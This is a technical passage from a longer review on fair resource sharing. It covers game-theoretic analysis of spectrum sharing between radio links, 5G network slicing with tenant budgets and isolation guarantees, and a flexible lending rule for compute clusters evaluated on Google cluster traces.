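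Etkin and colleagues calculate how much of its rate a link can lose because the best proportionally fair division is unenforceable. The worst loss is about 5 per cent when signals are weak compared with noise. When signals are ten times as strong as noise, it can reach 50 per cent, but only if the two cross-gains are very unequal.

### Patience, detection and identity

The trigger strategy relies on the game having no known last round. If the links know when the game ends and each round has a single equilibrium, they won't cooperate in any round. Both will spread in the last round, so neither gains by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

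Tan and Guttag (2026), in *The 802.11 MAC Protocol Leads to Inefficient Equilibria*, find this problem in Wi-Fi's standard access rule, which gives devices equal numbers of transmissions regardless of length. In their example, a device with a poor connection can slow down to lose less data and occupy the channel for longer. Its rate rises from 0.96 to just over 1, while its neighbour's falls from 1.6 to less than 1.1. This outcome is the only equilibrium of each round, so it persists when the game is repeated a known number of times. Guaranteeing each device a long-term share of channel time removes the incentive to slow down, because doing so no longer brings extra time. With half the time guaranteed, the first device would get 0.96 at the fast speed and 0.76 at the slow one.

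Links also have to notice cheating. Etkin and colleagues assume that after each period, every link sees what the others did. If a violation at *h* = 0.5 went unnoticed for 100 periods, the lowest δ that sustains the split would rise from 0.04 to 0.97. False alarms are also a problem, because under the trigger strategy a single measurement error ends cooperation forever. Etkin and colleagues suggest limiting the punishment to a fixed number of periods. In this example, one period is enough if δ is at least 0.04, because a link that cheats gains 0.08 and then loses 2.26.

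A link might also lie about its reception to get a better division. Etkin and colleagues propose tests to detect such lies. If a receiver overstates how well it hears a transmitter, the transmitter can send a message at the highest speed the claim implies, and the receiver will fail to decode it. They also show that in dense networks, and for several common definitions of fairness, a link acting alone gains nothing by lying.

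With two links, it is obvious who cheated. With many, the trigger strategy still works without identifying the culprit, but it punishes everyone. A device that is only passing through has little to fear from future retaliation, and some users cannot retaliate at all. Hellbourg (2026), in *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?*, considers radio telescopes, which only listen. Protecting them requires a regulator that can fine transmitters or withdraw their access. Let *G* be a transmitter's gain from breaking a quiet period, *K* its cost of staying quiet, *F* the fine and *L* the value of the future access it would lose. It stays quiet if

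$$G + K < p\,(F + L),$$

where *p* is the probability that someone detects the violation and traces it to the right transmitter. If the fine and the lost access are together worth 20 times *G* + *K*, *p* must exceed 5 per cent. To raise it, Hellbourg proposes hidden identifying marks in transmitted signals.

Even high compliance may not be enough for a telescope, because one violator can ruin an observation. If each of 100 transmitters independently interrupts 1 per cent of quiet periods, only 37 per cent of those periods stay quiet. Hellbourg concludes that permanent allocations remain essential for the most sensitive observations and that dynamic sharing should be limited to neighbouring bands, with strict safeguards.

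### Sharing with a user who has priority

So far, neither link has had priority over the other. Castaño-Yepes, Herrera and Parra-Domínguez (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Resource Allocation under Institutional Asymmetry*, study two players who may choose the same resource when one of them has priority. The model is general and does not include radio physics.

A resource is worth *v* to a player who uses it alone. If both use it, a fraction λ of the value is lost to competition, and the player without priority gets a fraction α of the rest. The priority player also receives an extra benefit β, and the other bears an extra cost γ. Compared with use by one player alone, sharing at least maintains total welfare if

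$$\beta - \gamma \ge \lambda v,$$

and the player without priority has no reason to leave if

$$(1-\lambda)\,\alpha v \ge \gamma.$$

The priority player never gains by leaving, since its payoff from sharing cannot be negative. Suppose *v* = 10, λ = 0.2 and α = 0.25. Competition then destroys 2 units, and the weaker player gets 2 of the remaining 8.

| β | γ | Priority player | Other player | Total, against 10 for use by one | Result |
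|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 13 | Sharing is better and lasts |
| 6 | 3 | 12 | −1 | 11 | Sharing is better, but the weaker player leaves |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | Sharing is worse, but lasts |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | −1 | 6 | Sharing is worse, and the weaker player leaves |

In the second row, the weaker player gains 1 by leaving and the priority player loses 2. If the priority player could pay the weaker player between 1 and 2 to stay, both would be better off than if the weaker player left, but the model has no side payments. In the third row, the weaker player stays for a payoff of 1, although its presence lowers the priority player's payoff by 3.

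A fee for access would not make sharing efficient in this model. If the weaker player's cost is a payment to the priority player, β equals γ, and the first condition fails whenever competition destroys any value. Sharing can raise the total only if the priority player gains more from priority than the other player loses. The model also leaves out the usual reason for pooling, which is to use one player's resource when it would otherwise be idle.

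The condition for staying is also weaker than an isolation guarantee, because it compares sharing with getting nothing from the resource, whereas a player with an entitlement could use its own part instead. If the weaker player owned a quarter of the resource and could use it separately for a quarter of the value, it would get 2.5 under a fixed partition, compared with 1 in the first row, where sharing is both efficient and stable.

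## Mobile network slices that spread a fixed budget over many cells

In a mobile network, each base station controls who uses its cell, so it can enforce a division of the band, which no one could do for the two radio links. It is harder to divide many cells at once among parties whose customers move around. Caballero and colleagues study this problem for network slicing, a feature of fifth-generation (5G) networks that lets several tenants run separate services on the same equipment. A tenant may be a phone company, a carmaker that connects its vehicles or a city with its own sensors.

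Under a fixed partition, a tenant that has paid for half the network gets half of every cell. If most of its customers gather at a stadium, they still share only half of the stadium's cell, while the tenant's half of other cells goes unused.

### A budget in place of a fixed fraction

Share-constrained proportional allocation lets tenants move their claims from cell to cell. Tenant *o* has a budget $s_o$, equal to its entitlement, and all the budgets add up to 1. It splits this budget among its users, giving user *u* a weight $w_u$. Each cell then divides its capacity in proportion to the weights placed there. If $l_b$ is the total weight in cell *b*, and $c_u$ is the data rate that user *u* would get with the cell to itself, the user's rate is

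$$r_u = \frac{w_u}{l_b}\,c_u .$$

If only one tenant has users in a cell, they get all of its capacity, even with no weight.

Dividing a single pool in proportion to requests rewards users who exaggerate their needs. In a sliced mobile network, each tenant's fixed budget limits this, because a tenant that asks for more in one cell must ask for less in another.

Economists call this arrangement a Fisher market. Buyers spend their whole budgets because the budgets are worthless outside the market. The total of the bids for a good acts as its price. In a cell where the weights total 0.8, a tenant with a weight of 0.08 gets a tenth of the capacity. The outcome is socially optimal if buyers ignore their own effect on prices. That assumption is reasonable with thousands of buyers but not with a few tenants, each of which can see that its bid raises the price.

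### Proof of the isolation guarantee

Let $a_b$ be the weight that the other tenants have placed in cell *b*, and let *A* be the sum of $a_b$ over the cells where tenant *o* has users. Suppose tenant *o* spreads its budget in proportion to the others' load, placing $d_b = s_o a_b / A$ in cell *b*. Its fraction of the cell is then

$$\frac{d_b}{d_b + a_b} = \frac{s_o}{s_o + A} \;\ge\; s_o .$$

The load $a_b$ cancels, so the tenant gets the same fraction of every cell it uses. The inequality holds because *A* is at most $1 - s_o$, the sum of the others' budgets. Within each cell, the tenant can divide its fraction among its users just as it would under the fixed partition. Every user then gets at least its fixed-partition rate, so the tenant gets at least its fixed-partition payoff under any utility that rises with its users' rates. The tenant can reply this way to whatever the others do, so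 it also gets at least that payoff in every pure Nash equilibrium.

The cap on the others' total budget is essential. A tenant with a budget of 0.5 can secure half of every cell when the others' budgets also total 0.5. If the others could place 4.5, the same reply would secure only a tenth. If they place 0.2 of their 0.5 in cells where the tenant has no users, *A* falls to 0.3 and the tenant gets 62.5 per cent of each cell it uses.

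Suppose two tenants each have a budget of 1/2, and one places 0.4 in the first cell and 0.1 in the second. The other tenant can get half of each cell by matching that split. If it places 0.25 in each cell instead, it gets 38 per cent of the first and 71 per cent of the second. The even split gives it more capacity in total, but is worse if it cares most about its worst-served users.

### How tenants value their users' rates

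Caballero and colleagues describe such preferences with α-fair utility. A tenant gives each user a priority $\phi_u$, with priorities adding up to 1, and maximises

$$U_o = \sum_u \phi_u f(r_u), \qquad f(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{r^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} & \alpha \neq 1,\\[2mm] \log r & \alpha = 1. \end{cases}$$

A tenant with α = 0 maximises the weighted sum of its users' rates. At α = 1, doubling one user's rate makes up for halving the rate of another with the same priority. At α = 2, the tenant minimises the average time its users take to send a bit. As α grows without limit, the tenant cares only about the user with the lowest rate.

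In the example, suppose the tenant has one user in each cell, with equal priorities and equally good reception. Its best reply to the other tenant's 0.4 and 0.1 depends on α:

| α | Weight in cell 1 | Weight in cell 2 | Fraction of cell 1 | Fraction of cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.267 | 0.233 | 40% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.190 | 44% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 45% | 63% |
| No limit | 0.400 | 0.100 | 50% | 50% |

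Only the last tenant chooses to match the other's load exactly. The other tenants accept less than half of the crowded cell because they value what they gain in the emptier one more. So although a tenant can have its entitlement in every cell it uses, the equilibrium guarantee applies to its utility, not to each cell or each user.

### When a tenant must see the others' load

The proof shows only that a tenant can get at least what a fixed partition would give it if it sets its weights in response to the other tenants' load, because the weights it needs depend on that load in each cell. A tenant could work out the load by varying its own weights and observing the results.

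A tenant that cares only about its worst-served user needs this information. If it commits 0.25 to each of two cells, the other tenant can put its whole 0.5 in one of them, leaving the first tenant with a third of that cell. With any other split, the first tenant could be left with less than a third of one cell.

At α = 1, however, there is a safe split that requires no information about the others. The tenant gives each user the weight $s_o\phi_u$, in proportion to its priority. Let $p_b$ be the total priority of its users in cell *b*. Under the fixed partition, its best choice would give user *u* a fraction $s_o\phi_u/p_b$ of the cell. Under sharing, the user gets $s_o\phi_u/l_b$. The tenant's gain over the partition is therefore

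$$\sum_b p_b \log\frac{p_b}{l_b} \;\ge\; 0 .$$

By Gibbs' inequality, this sum is never negative when the $p_b$ add up to 1 and the $l_b$ to at most 1. The result again depends on the cap on budgets. Zheng and de Veciana (2019) prove the corresponding result in *Elastic Multi-resource Network Slicing* for users who need several resources at once, such as a radio channel and a processor. In the example, the even split gives the tenant 38 and 71 per cent, with a geometric mean of 52 per cent, compared with 50 under the partition.

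The argument extends to every α from 0 to 2, although the safe split is then not always proportional to priority. Tenants in this range therefore have a fixed-strategy guarantee, which is stronger than the reply guarantee that Caballero and colleagues prove for all tenants. The argument can fail when α is above 2. For example, a tenant with α = 3 and one user in each of two cells minimises the sum of $1/r^2$. The sum is 4 + 4 = 8 under the fixed partition, but 9 + 1 = 10 if the tenant splits its budget evenly and a rival concentrates in one cell.

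### Whether play settles down

Caballero and colleagues prove that the game has a Nash equilibrium whenever every tenant's α is above 0, even if the values differ, assuming that at least two tenants have users in every cell. Earlier work had covered α = 0. The proof first adds an imaginary tenant that places a tiny weight in each cell, so that small changes in the others' weights cannot cause jumps in a tenant's best reply. A fixed-point theorem then shows that this modified game has an equilibrium. As the imaginary tenant's weight shrinks to zero, the real tenants' equilibrium weights stay above a positive minimum, and their limit is an equilibrium of the original game, which may have other equilibria too.

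If tenants take turns in a fixed order, each choosing its best reply to the current loads, play converges to an equilibrium when every α is between 1 and 2. The proof tracks the largest proportional change that any tenant makes to a weight. When the load facing a tenant changes by some proportion, the tenant's own weights change by a smaller proportion, so the adjustments shrink from round to round.

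At α = 0, play may never converge. For the remaining values, Caballero and colleagues ran up to ten million random scenarios, with 2 to 12 tenants, 10 to 90 base stations and α from 0.01 to 30. All of them converged, in about 8 rounds when α was at most 1 and about 16 when α was 3.

### What strategic bidding costs

A tenant gains little by adding weight in a cell where it already holds most of the load, because it is mainly competing with itself. Strategic tenants therefore shift weight towards cells where others make up more of the load. At α = 1, a tenant's best weight for each user is proportional to the user's priority times the others' fraction of the load in that cell. Weights proportional to priority alone maximise total utility. They also make a tenant safe without any information, so the outcome would be optimal if every tenant with α = 1 played safe in this way.

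In an example adapted from Caballero and colleagues, two tenants each have a budget of 1/2. Tenant 1 has ten users with equal priorities, nine in cell 1 and one in cell 2. Tenant 2 has a single user, also in cell 2. The optimal weights in cell 2 are 0.05 for tenant 1's user and 0.5 for tenant 2's, which gives tenant 2's user 91 per cent of the cell. But tenant 1 has no competition in cell 1 and needs no weight there, so it moves its whole budget to cell 2 and takes half of that cell. Tenant 2 gets exactly what the fixed partition would have given it, so the guarantee holds, but tenant 1 keeps all of the gain from pooling.

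To measure such losses, Caballero and colleagues set α = 1 for every tenant and weight the tenants' utilities by their budgets. They define the price of anarchy as the best possible total utility minus the total at equilibrium. Multiplying all capacities by *k* adds log *k* to total utility, so a loss can be expressed as the extra capacity needed to offset it. In the example, the loss is 0.21, equivalent to 24 per cent more capacity.

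They prove that the loss is never more than log *e*, which is 1 in natural logarithms. At worst, then, strategic tenants would need 2.7 times the capacity to do as well as the optimum. The same proof yields a better bound. Write $l_b^*$ for the load in cell *b* under the optimal weights. At equilibrium, no tenant gains by switching to its optimal weights, and if it did switch, the load in a cell would be at most $l_b + l_b^*$. Adding up over tenants gives

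$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \sum_b l_b^* \log\frac{l_b + l_b^*}{l_b^*} \;\le\; \log \sum_b (l_b + l_b^*) = \log 2 .$$

The second inequality holds because the logarithm is concave and the $l_b^*$ add up to 1, so doubling the capacity is always enough. Caballero and colleagues state that some game reaches log *e*, but the game they offer, which is the example above with a very large number of users in cell 1, does not. Its loss is $s_2\log(1/s_2)$, which is never more than 0.37, and 44 per cent more capacity would make up for it.

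They also ask whether a tenant would prefer the resources of another tenant with the same budget. At α = 1, swapping could raise its utility by at most 0.060, equivalent to about 6 per cent more rate for all its users. They construct a case where the gain is 0.041, but in their random scenarios no tenant gains from swapping.

### Gains over the fixed partition

The main simulations cover a dense network of 57 sectors, each acting as a cell, with base stations 200 metres apart. Users move at random, and their rates depend on distance, obstacles and interference. Caballero and colleagues found that when α was at most 1, the fixed partition would need up to 50 per cent more capacity to match the utility under sharing. In the same range, sharing with strategic tenants would need less than 5 per cent more to match the social optimum, far below the theoretical bound.

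The gains were smaller at higher α, where a tenant wants nearly equal rates for all its users and so has less freedom to take advantage of emptier cells. In a test of protection, one of three tenants varied its α while the other two kept theirs at 1 and 4. Those two tenants' utility changed little and stayed above what a fixed partition would have given them.

How much a tenant gains depends on where its users are compared with everyone else's. Zheng, Caballero and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical Multiplexing and Traffic Shaping Games for Network Slicing*, derive a formula for a simpler rule under which each tenant divides its budget equally among its active users. Their measure is delay, the average time a user takes to send a bit. Let $p_b$ now be the fraction of a tenant's users in cell *b*, and $g_b$ the average of this fraction over all tenants, weighted by budget. If the network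 is heavily loaded and reception is equally good everywhere, the delay under the fixed partition divided by the delay under sharing is

$$\frac{\sum_b p_b^2}{\sum_b p_b\, g_b}.$$

Suppose two tenants with equal budgets share two cells. If one tenant has 80 per cent of its users in the first cell and the other has 80 per cent in the second, the ratio is 0.68/0.5, or 1.36, for both. If both have 80 per cent in the same cell, the ratio is 1 and neither gains. As in a single pool, the gain depends on how much the tenants' needs coincide, but here the needs differ across places instead of periods.

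Zheng and colleagues simulated four tenants with equal budgets on 57 sectors. At the highest load, the ratios were:

| Where the users are | Delay under the partition ÷ delay under sharing |
|---|---|
| All tenants spread evenly | 1.01 |
| All tenants crowded in the same places | 1.01 |
| Each tenant crowded in different places | 1.83 |
| Two crowded tenants, in a mixed network | 1.70 |
| Two evenly spread tenants, in the same mixed network | 1.24 |

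The formula implies that gains are larger when the network is less busy. For one randomly chosen user, sharing cut the average delay by 36% under light load (from 6.6 to 4.2) and by 15% under heavy load (from 19.7 to 16.8).

Zheng and colleagues also compare sharing with a more demanding alternative, generalized processor sharing in each cell, where the tenants present divide the capacity that absent tenants leave unused. In the mixed network, the two evenly spread tenants did worse under the budget rule than under generalized processor sharing, although the overall gain was between 1.26 and 1.5. Tenants who are guaranteed to do at least as well as under a fixed partition can therefore still do worse than under a partition that reassigns idle capacity.

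### Tenants that do not optimise

The equal-weight rule is attractive because tenants don't have to calculate anything, but it may not give them the guarantee. Suppose tenant 1 has six users in cell 1 and four in cell 2, while tenant 2 has ten users, all in cell 1. Budgets are equal, so every user has a weight of 0.05, and any user alone in a cell would get a rate of 1. For tenant 1, the results are:

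| | Fixed partition | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each user in cell 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| Rate of each user in cell 2 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| Average delay (1/rate) | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| Geometric mean of the rates | 0.098 | 0.109 |

A tenant with α = 1 judges by the geometric mean and gains 11 per cent, while one with α = 2 judges by delay and loses 8 per cent. The latter could have avoided the loss without knowing anything about tenant 2 by splitting its budget in proportion to the square of its number of users in each cell, 36 to 16, which brings the average delay back to exactly 10.4.

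Zheng and de Veciana study a general version of the rule, α-share-constrained slicing (α-SCS). The network takes the tenants' weights as given and chooses the allocation that maximises the sum of the tenants' utilities, with each user's rate measured relative to its weight. If each user needs only one cell, the result is the usual division in proportion to weights. The rule also covers a self-driving car that needs a radio channel, a link to the core network and computing power in fixed proportions, so that a shortage of any one lowers its rate.

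At α = 1, no tenant loses compared with the fixed partition, and none would prefer the resources of another tenant with the same or a smaller budget. For other values, Zheng and de Veciana bound the loss using the shadow prices of the resources, meaning how much total utility would rise with a little more of each. When every user needs one cell, the bound simplifies to

$$U_o^{\text{partition}} - U_o^{\text{sharing}} \;\le\; s_o\Big(\sum_b l_b^{\alpha} - \sum_b p_b\, l_b^{\alpha-1}\Big),$$

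where $p_b$ is the fraction of the tenant's weight in cell *b*. At α = 1, both sums equal 1 and the loss cannot be positive. In the example with α = 2, the bound allows tenant 1's average delay to rise by 2.4, and it actually rises by 0.8. The theorem as printed has the two terms in the opposite order, which would rule out any loss in this example. The order given here follows from the duality argument in the proof.

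Zheng and de Veciana point out that without the cap on each tenant's total weight, the loss could be arbitrarily large. In one of their simulations, the cap also improved performance. Two tenants with equal budgets and equal traffic shared a single resource, and each user left once its job was done. The cap raised average throughput by about 10 per cent compared with a rule that gave every user its tenant's full weight. The likely reason is that the tenant with fewer users at the moment serves them faster, so they leave sooner. The two tenants were busy at the same time less often under the cap.

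### Turning users away

All these guarantees are for a given set of users. If a tenant's users double in number, it must divide the same budget among twice as many, and its fixed-partition payoff falls too. A tenant that has promised its users a certain quality may have to turn some of them away.

Zheng and colleagues model this as a second game. Each tenant chooses the probability of admitting a new user in each cell, and tries to keep as many users on the network as possible without exceeding a limit on their average delay. One tenant's admissions affect the others' delay, and so change which probabilities the others can choose within their limits. The game has an equilibrium, but the tenants' choices may oscillate if they simply respond to each other. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose a central coordinator that penalises tenants for breaking their delay limits and restricts how much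 they change their choices at each step. This procedure converged within three rounds in their simulation.

When far more people want to join than the network can serve, and tenants can spread their admitted users evenly over the cells, sharing multiplies the number a tenant can carry by

$$\frac{s_o d - s_o}{s_o d - 1},$$

where *d* is the delay limit as a multiple of the delay for a user with a cell to itself. A tenant with a third of the budget and a limit of 10 can carry about 3 users per cell, compared with 2.33 under the partition, or 29 per cent more. The partition costs it so much because even a lone user in a private third of a cell has a delay of 3. The gain is largest for tenants with small budgets or strict delay limits. In the simulations, some tenants carried almost 60 per cent more users at moderate arrival rates, but there was no gain when traffic was so light that everyone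 could be admitted anyway.

### Guaranteeing a minimum rate

A guaranteed fraction of a cell does not guarantee a data rate. Suppose a tenant has ten users in a cell who each need 0.2 megabits per second. If each could get 20 megabits per second with the cell to itself, the ten together need a tenth of the cell. If they are at the edge of the cell, where each could get only 2 megabits per second, they need the whole cell.

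One answer is to reserve capacity in particular cells. Reservations can ensure that a service works, but the tenant has to keep changing them as its users move, and the overhead often makes these adjustments coarse and slow. Budgets adapt quickly but give no advance guarantee for any given cell. *Constrained Network Slicing Games* (Zheng, de Veciana and Banchs, 2020) combines the two in a scheme called GREET.

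Under GREET, a tenant has a guaranteed fraction of each cell, which can differ from cell to cell, and possibly an extra budget. It can distribute the total across cells as it likes. If the bids in a cell add up to 1 or less, the cell divides its capacity in proportion to them, as before. If they add up to more, a tenant that bids less than its guaranteed fraction gets its bid. A tenant that bids more gets its guaranteed fraction, plus a share of the remaining capacity in proportion to how far its bid exceeds that fraction.

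Suppose two tenants have guarantees of 0.5 and 0.3 in a cell and bid 0.6 and 0.9. The guarantees leave 0.2 of the cell, which is split in proportion to the excess bids of 0.1 and 0.6, so the tenants get 0.53 and 0.47 of the cell. A simple proportional division would have given them 0.40 and 0.60, leaving the first tenant below its guarantee. A tenant that bids exactly its guaranteed fraction in a cell gets at least that fraction, whatever the others bid. If that fraction is large enough for its users' minimum rates, they will get those rates too.

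The game is less stable, however. Suppose two tenants each have a user in cell *a* who needs a quarter of it and gains nothing from more, and another in cell *b* who always benefits from a higher rate. A tenant can hold a quarter of cell *a* with only a third of the weight that the other has placed there. Each therefore keeps cutting its weight in cell *a* to a third of the other's and moving the difference to cell *b*, so no pair of positive weights is stable. Zheng and colleagues prove that setting a minimum weight per user, however small, restores an equilibrium.

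Even then, tenants that take turns making their best replies may never reach equilibrium. In a second example, each of three tenants has one user who needs three quarters of a cell and another user in the next cell around a ring. Each tenant has a budget of 0.8. A tenant that faces heavy competition for the first user's cell bids 0.75 there. If it faces almost none, it bids only 0.15 and moves the rest of its budget to the next cell, which creates heavy competition for another tenant. The bids for the first users alternate between these two levels forever.

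Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest a simpler policy, in which each tenant first gives its users the weights they need for their minimum rates and then divides the rest of its budget by priority. With *V* tenants, the policy converges if no tenant needs more than a fraction 1/(2*V* − 1) of any cell for its minimum rates. For four tenants the limit is one seventh, which would rule out many services that depend on guarantees. In simulations, the policy usually converged within a few rounds even when this condition failed.

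In those simulations, which again used 57 sectors, two tenants promised their users at least 0.2 megabits per second, with enough reserved capacity to keep failures below 1 per cent, and two others promised nothing. Under simple budgets, the first two missed that rate more often as the other tenants' budgets grew. GREET kept failures below the target and reduced them by up to a factor of ten compared with simple budgets, with about the same total utility. Reservations also kept failures close to the target, but with lower utility, because tenants could not move unused claims to the cells where their users were. GREET had somewhat more failures than the social optimum, in which tenants give up capacity to help each other meet their minimum rates.

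## A computing pool divided afresh in each period

Tenants of a mobile network gain from sharing when their customers gather in different places, while users of a computer cluster gain when they are busy at different times. Freeman and colleagues study a pool of identical units, such as processors, that a rule divides again in every round. Agent *i* contributes an endowment of $e_i$ units per round and is entitled to the same number. At the start of each round, it reports its demand. The division can depend on the reports made so far but not on future ones.

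A unit is worth *H* to an agent up to its true demand $d_i$, and a smaller amount *L* beyond it. An agent that receives *a* units in a round therefore gets

$$u_i(a) = H\min(a, d_i) + L\max(a - d_i, 0),$$

and its payoffs add up over the rounds. Allocations may be fractions, which stand for probabilities of getting a whole unit. If *L* is zero, one simple rule has every property that the designer could want. If *L* is even slightly above zero, no rule does.

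### Surplus units worth nothing

Suppose that *L* = 0 and the system applies max-min fairness separately in each round, in proportion to endowments. This rule is Pareto efficient because allocations rise until the units run out or everyone has what they asked for.

It is also strategy-proof. An agent that gets its full demand has nothing to gain by lying, so suppose that an honest agent *i* gets less than its demand. The pool has then run out, and no other agent has more than *i* relative to its endowment. If a false report raised *i*'s allocation from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, some other agent *j* would have to drop from $a_j$ to $a_j'$, which is less than it asked for. This would mean that

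$$\frac{a_j'}{e_j} < \frac{a_j}{e_j} \le \frac{a_i}{e_i} < \frac{a_i'}{e_i}.$$

Agent *j* would be short of units and further behind than *i*, so max-min fairness would move units from *i* to *j* until *j* had enough or was no longer further behind. The false report therefore cannot raise *i*'s allocation. It cannot help *i* in later rounds either, because each round's division does not depend on earlier rounds.

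An agent that asks for exactly its endowment always receives it, and an agent that reports honestly does at least as well, so the isolation guarantee follows. Zahedi and Freeman know of no other rule that combines all three properties, but they object that a rule without memory gives no priority to agents that lent in earlier periods.

### Surplus units worth something

Surplus units often have some value. An agent that has emptied its queue can use spare processors to run extra copies of tasks in case one copy fails or runs slowly. A computer that has more power than it needs to switch on all its processors can use the excess to run them faster.

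Freeman and colleagues call a rule efficient if it hands out every unit and never gives one agent a surplus unit while another has unmet demand. Suppose two agents have endowments of 1 and demands of 2 and 0. The fixed partition gives them payoffs of *H* and *L*. An efficient rule must give both units to the first agent, which leaves the second with a payoff of zero. Zero is less than any positive fraction of *L*, so no efficient rule can offer even a partial isolation guarantee.

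Efficiency also conflicts with strategy-proofness. Suppose both agents demand 0 units. An efficient rule still hands out both units, so at least one agent gets fewer than 2. If that agent claims a demand of 2, the rule must give it both units, so it gains by misreporting.

Efficiency here is a stronger requirement than Pareto efficiency. In the first example, the fixed partition is Pareto efficient because the second agent would lose *L* if its unit went to the first. The efficient allocation gives a higher total utility but leaves the second agent worse off.

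The loss can also be small in absolute terms. Under max-min fairness in each round, an honest agent still gets every useful unit that its own share would have provided, and can lose only surplus units. For example, if an agent with an endowment of 1 needs one unit every other round, and *H* = 1 and *L* = 0.1, the fixed partition gives it a value of 1.1 over two rounds. Honest reporting under max-min fairness gives it at least 1, or 91 per cent as much.

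The effect on reporting is more serious, because no agent loses by asking for more when every unit is worth something. If all agents ask for the whole pool in every round, each gets exactly its endowment, as it would under a fixed partition. This is an equilibrium, and it eliminates the entire gain from pooling.

Both impossibility proofs use a single round, in which an agent that gives up a surplus unit gets nothing in return. Over several rounds, it can get a unit back. If the two agents' demands are 2 and 0 in one round and 0 and 2 in the next, the fixed partition gives each agent *H* + *L*, while taking turns with the pool gives each 2*H*. Freeman and colleagues propose two rules that allow such exchanges. Both rules give each agent exactly as many units in total as it contributes and change only when it receives them.

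### Flexible lending

Under flexible lending, each agent starts with $R e_i$ tokens, one for every unit it will contribute over the *R* rounds. It gives up one token for each unit it receives, whether or not it wanted the unit, and receives no more units once its tokens run out.

In each round, the rule first caps each agent's request at the number of tokens the agent has left. If the capped requests add up to at least the whole pool, the rule divides the pool by max-min fairness. If they add up to less, every agent gets its capped request, and the rule then gives the surplus to agents that still have tokens, raising the smallest allocations first.

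In the following example, three agents each have an endowment of 1 and there are four rounds, so each agent starts with four tokens. Each cell gives the agent's demand, followed by its allocation.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 1.5 | 2 → 0.5 |
| Agent 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1.5 | 4 → 2.5 |

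Agent 1 has spent all its tokens by round 3, so it gets nothing in that round, although it wants a unit and the other two agents receive more than they need. The rule is inefficient here, but Agent 1 still ends up with four useful units, compared with three under the fixed partition.

Flexible lending is strategy-proof because a lie can change when an agent receives its units but not how many it receives in total. If an agent asks for too little and gets less as a result, it gives up units worth *H* each and gets the same number back in other rounds, where each is worth at most *H*. If it asks for too much and gets more, the extra units are worth only *L* each, and it later loses the same number of units, each worth at least *L*. Freeman and colleagues prove the result by correcting an agent's lies one at a time, from the last to the first, and showing that no correction hurts the agent.

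In the example, agent 1 could ask for 2 units in round 1 and save a token for round 3. It would still get four useful units.

The argument requires each unit to have one of only two values, *L* or *H*. Suppose agent 1's unit in round 2 were worth *M*, between *L* and *H*. By reporting no demand in that round, agent 1 would receive only half a unit then and have half a token left for round 3. It would trade half a unit at value *M* for half a unit at the higher value *H*. Freeman and colleagues identify intermediate values as an open problem.

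### Why flexible lending guarantees only half

Surplus units use up tokens, so an agent can run out before it needs its last units. Suppose eleven agents each have an endowment of 1, and there are ten rounds. Agent 1 needs one unit in the first round and one in the last. Agent 2 wants ten units in every round, and the others want nothing.

In round 1, agent 1 gets its unit and agent 2 gets ten, which uses up all of agent 2's tokens. In each of the next eight rounds, agent 1 and the nine other agents with tokens left must each take 1.1 units they don't want. Agent 1 therefore enters the last round with only 0.2 tokens. It gets 1.2 useful units in total, compared with 2 from its own share. With a hundred rounds and 101 agents, it would get 1.02.

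Freeman and colleagues prove that the loss is never more than half. While an agent has tokens, it gets at least as many useful units as its own share would provide. If agent *i* runs out with *m* rounds to go, it misses at most $m e_i$ useful units. The remaining agents divide the whole pool in those rounds, so they average at least one unit per round for each unit of endowment. By the end, all agents have received the same total relative to their endowments, so agent *i* must have been at least $m e_i$ units ahead when it ran out.

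Surplus units cannot have put it ahead, because the rule spreads them evenly. It must have got ahead through units it needed. If $U_i$ is the number of useful units it received, then $U_i \ge m e_i$, and

$$\text{useful units under the partition} \;\le\; U_i + m e_i \;\le\; 2U_i .$$

The full proof also covers the round in which the tokens run out. An agent's total number of units is the same either way, so it still gets at least half of its fixed-partition payoff when *L* is above zero.

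Freeman and colleagues also show that flexible lending approaches full efficiency as the number of rounds *R* grows, if the *n* agents have equal endowments and their demands follow the same random pattern. With a probability of at least $1 - n^3/R^{1/3}$, the rule achieves a fraction $1 - R^{-1/3}$ of the best possible total. This result is only about the limit. With ten agents, the probability bound becomes positive only after a billion rounds, which would take about 28,500 years at 15 minutes each.

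### Results on a month of demands at Google

The simulations are more informative about how the rule performs in practice. Freeman and colleagues used records from about 12,500 machines in a Google computer cluster over 29 days of May 2011 (Wilkes and Reiss, *ClusterData2011 2*). They divided the time into 15-minute rounds and measured each agent's demand by the number of processors its tasks requested. They left out agents with constant or very low demand and set each remaining agent's endowment equal to its average demand.

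Under flexible lending, the agent that did worst got 0.98 times as many useful units as under the fixed partition. On average, agents got 15 times as many. Total useful consumption was 97 per cent of what max-min fairness would achieve with honest reports.

The average is so large because some agents needed nothing in most rounds and a great deal in a few. Suppose an agent needs 20 units in one round and none in the other 19. Its average demand is 1, so its endowment is 1, and the fixed partition gives it one useful unit over the twenty rounds. With sharing it can get up to 20. The figure of 15 is an average of such ratios, and a small agent with rare bursts counts as much in it as a large agent with steady demand, so it does not mean that the cluster did 15 times as much useful work.

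Freeman and colleagues also tested random demands, drawn evenly between zero and twice each agent's endowment. In 100 runs, no agent did worse than under the partition. The possible gains were also much smaller. The partition already meets about three quarters of such demands, so no rule could raise an agent's useful units by much more than a third.

The choice of endowments helps flexible lending in both tests. An agent whose endowment equals its average demand starts with one token for each unit it will need. An agent that needs more than it contributes would run out of tokens sooner.

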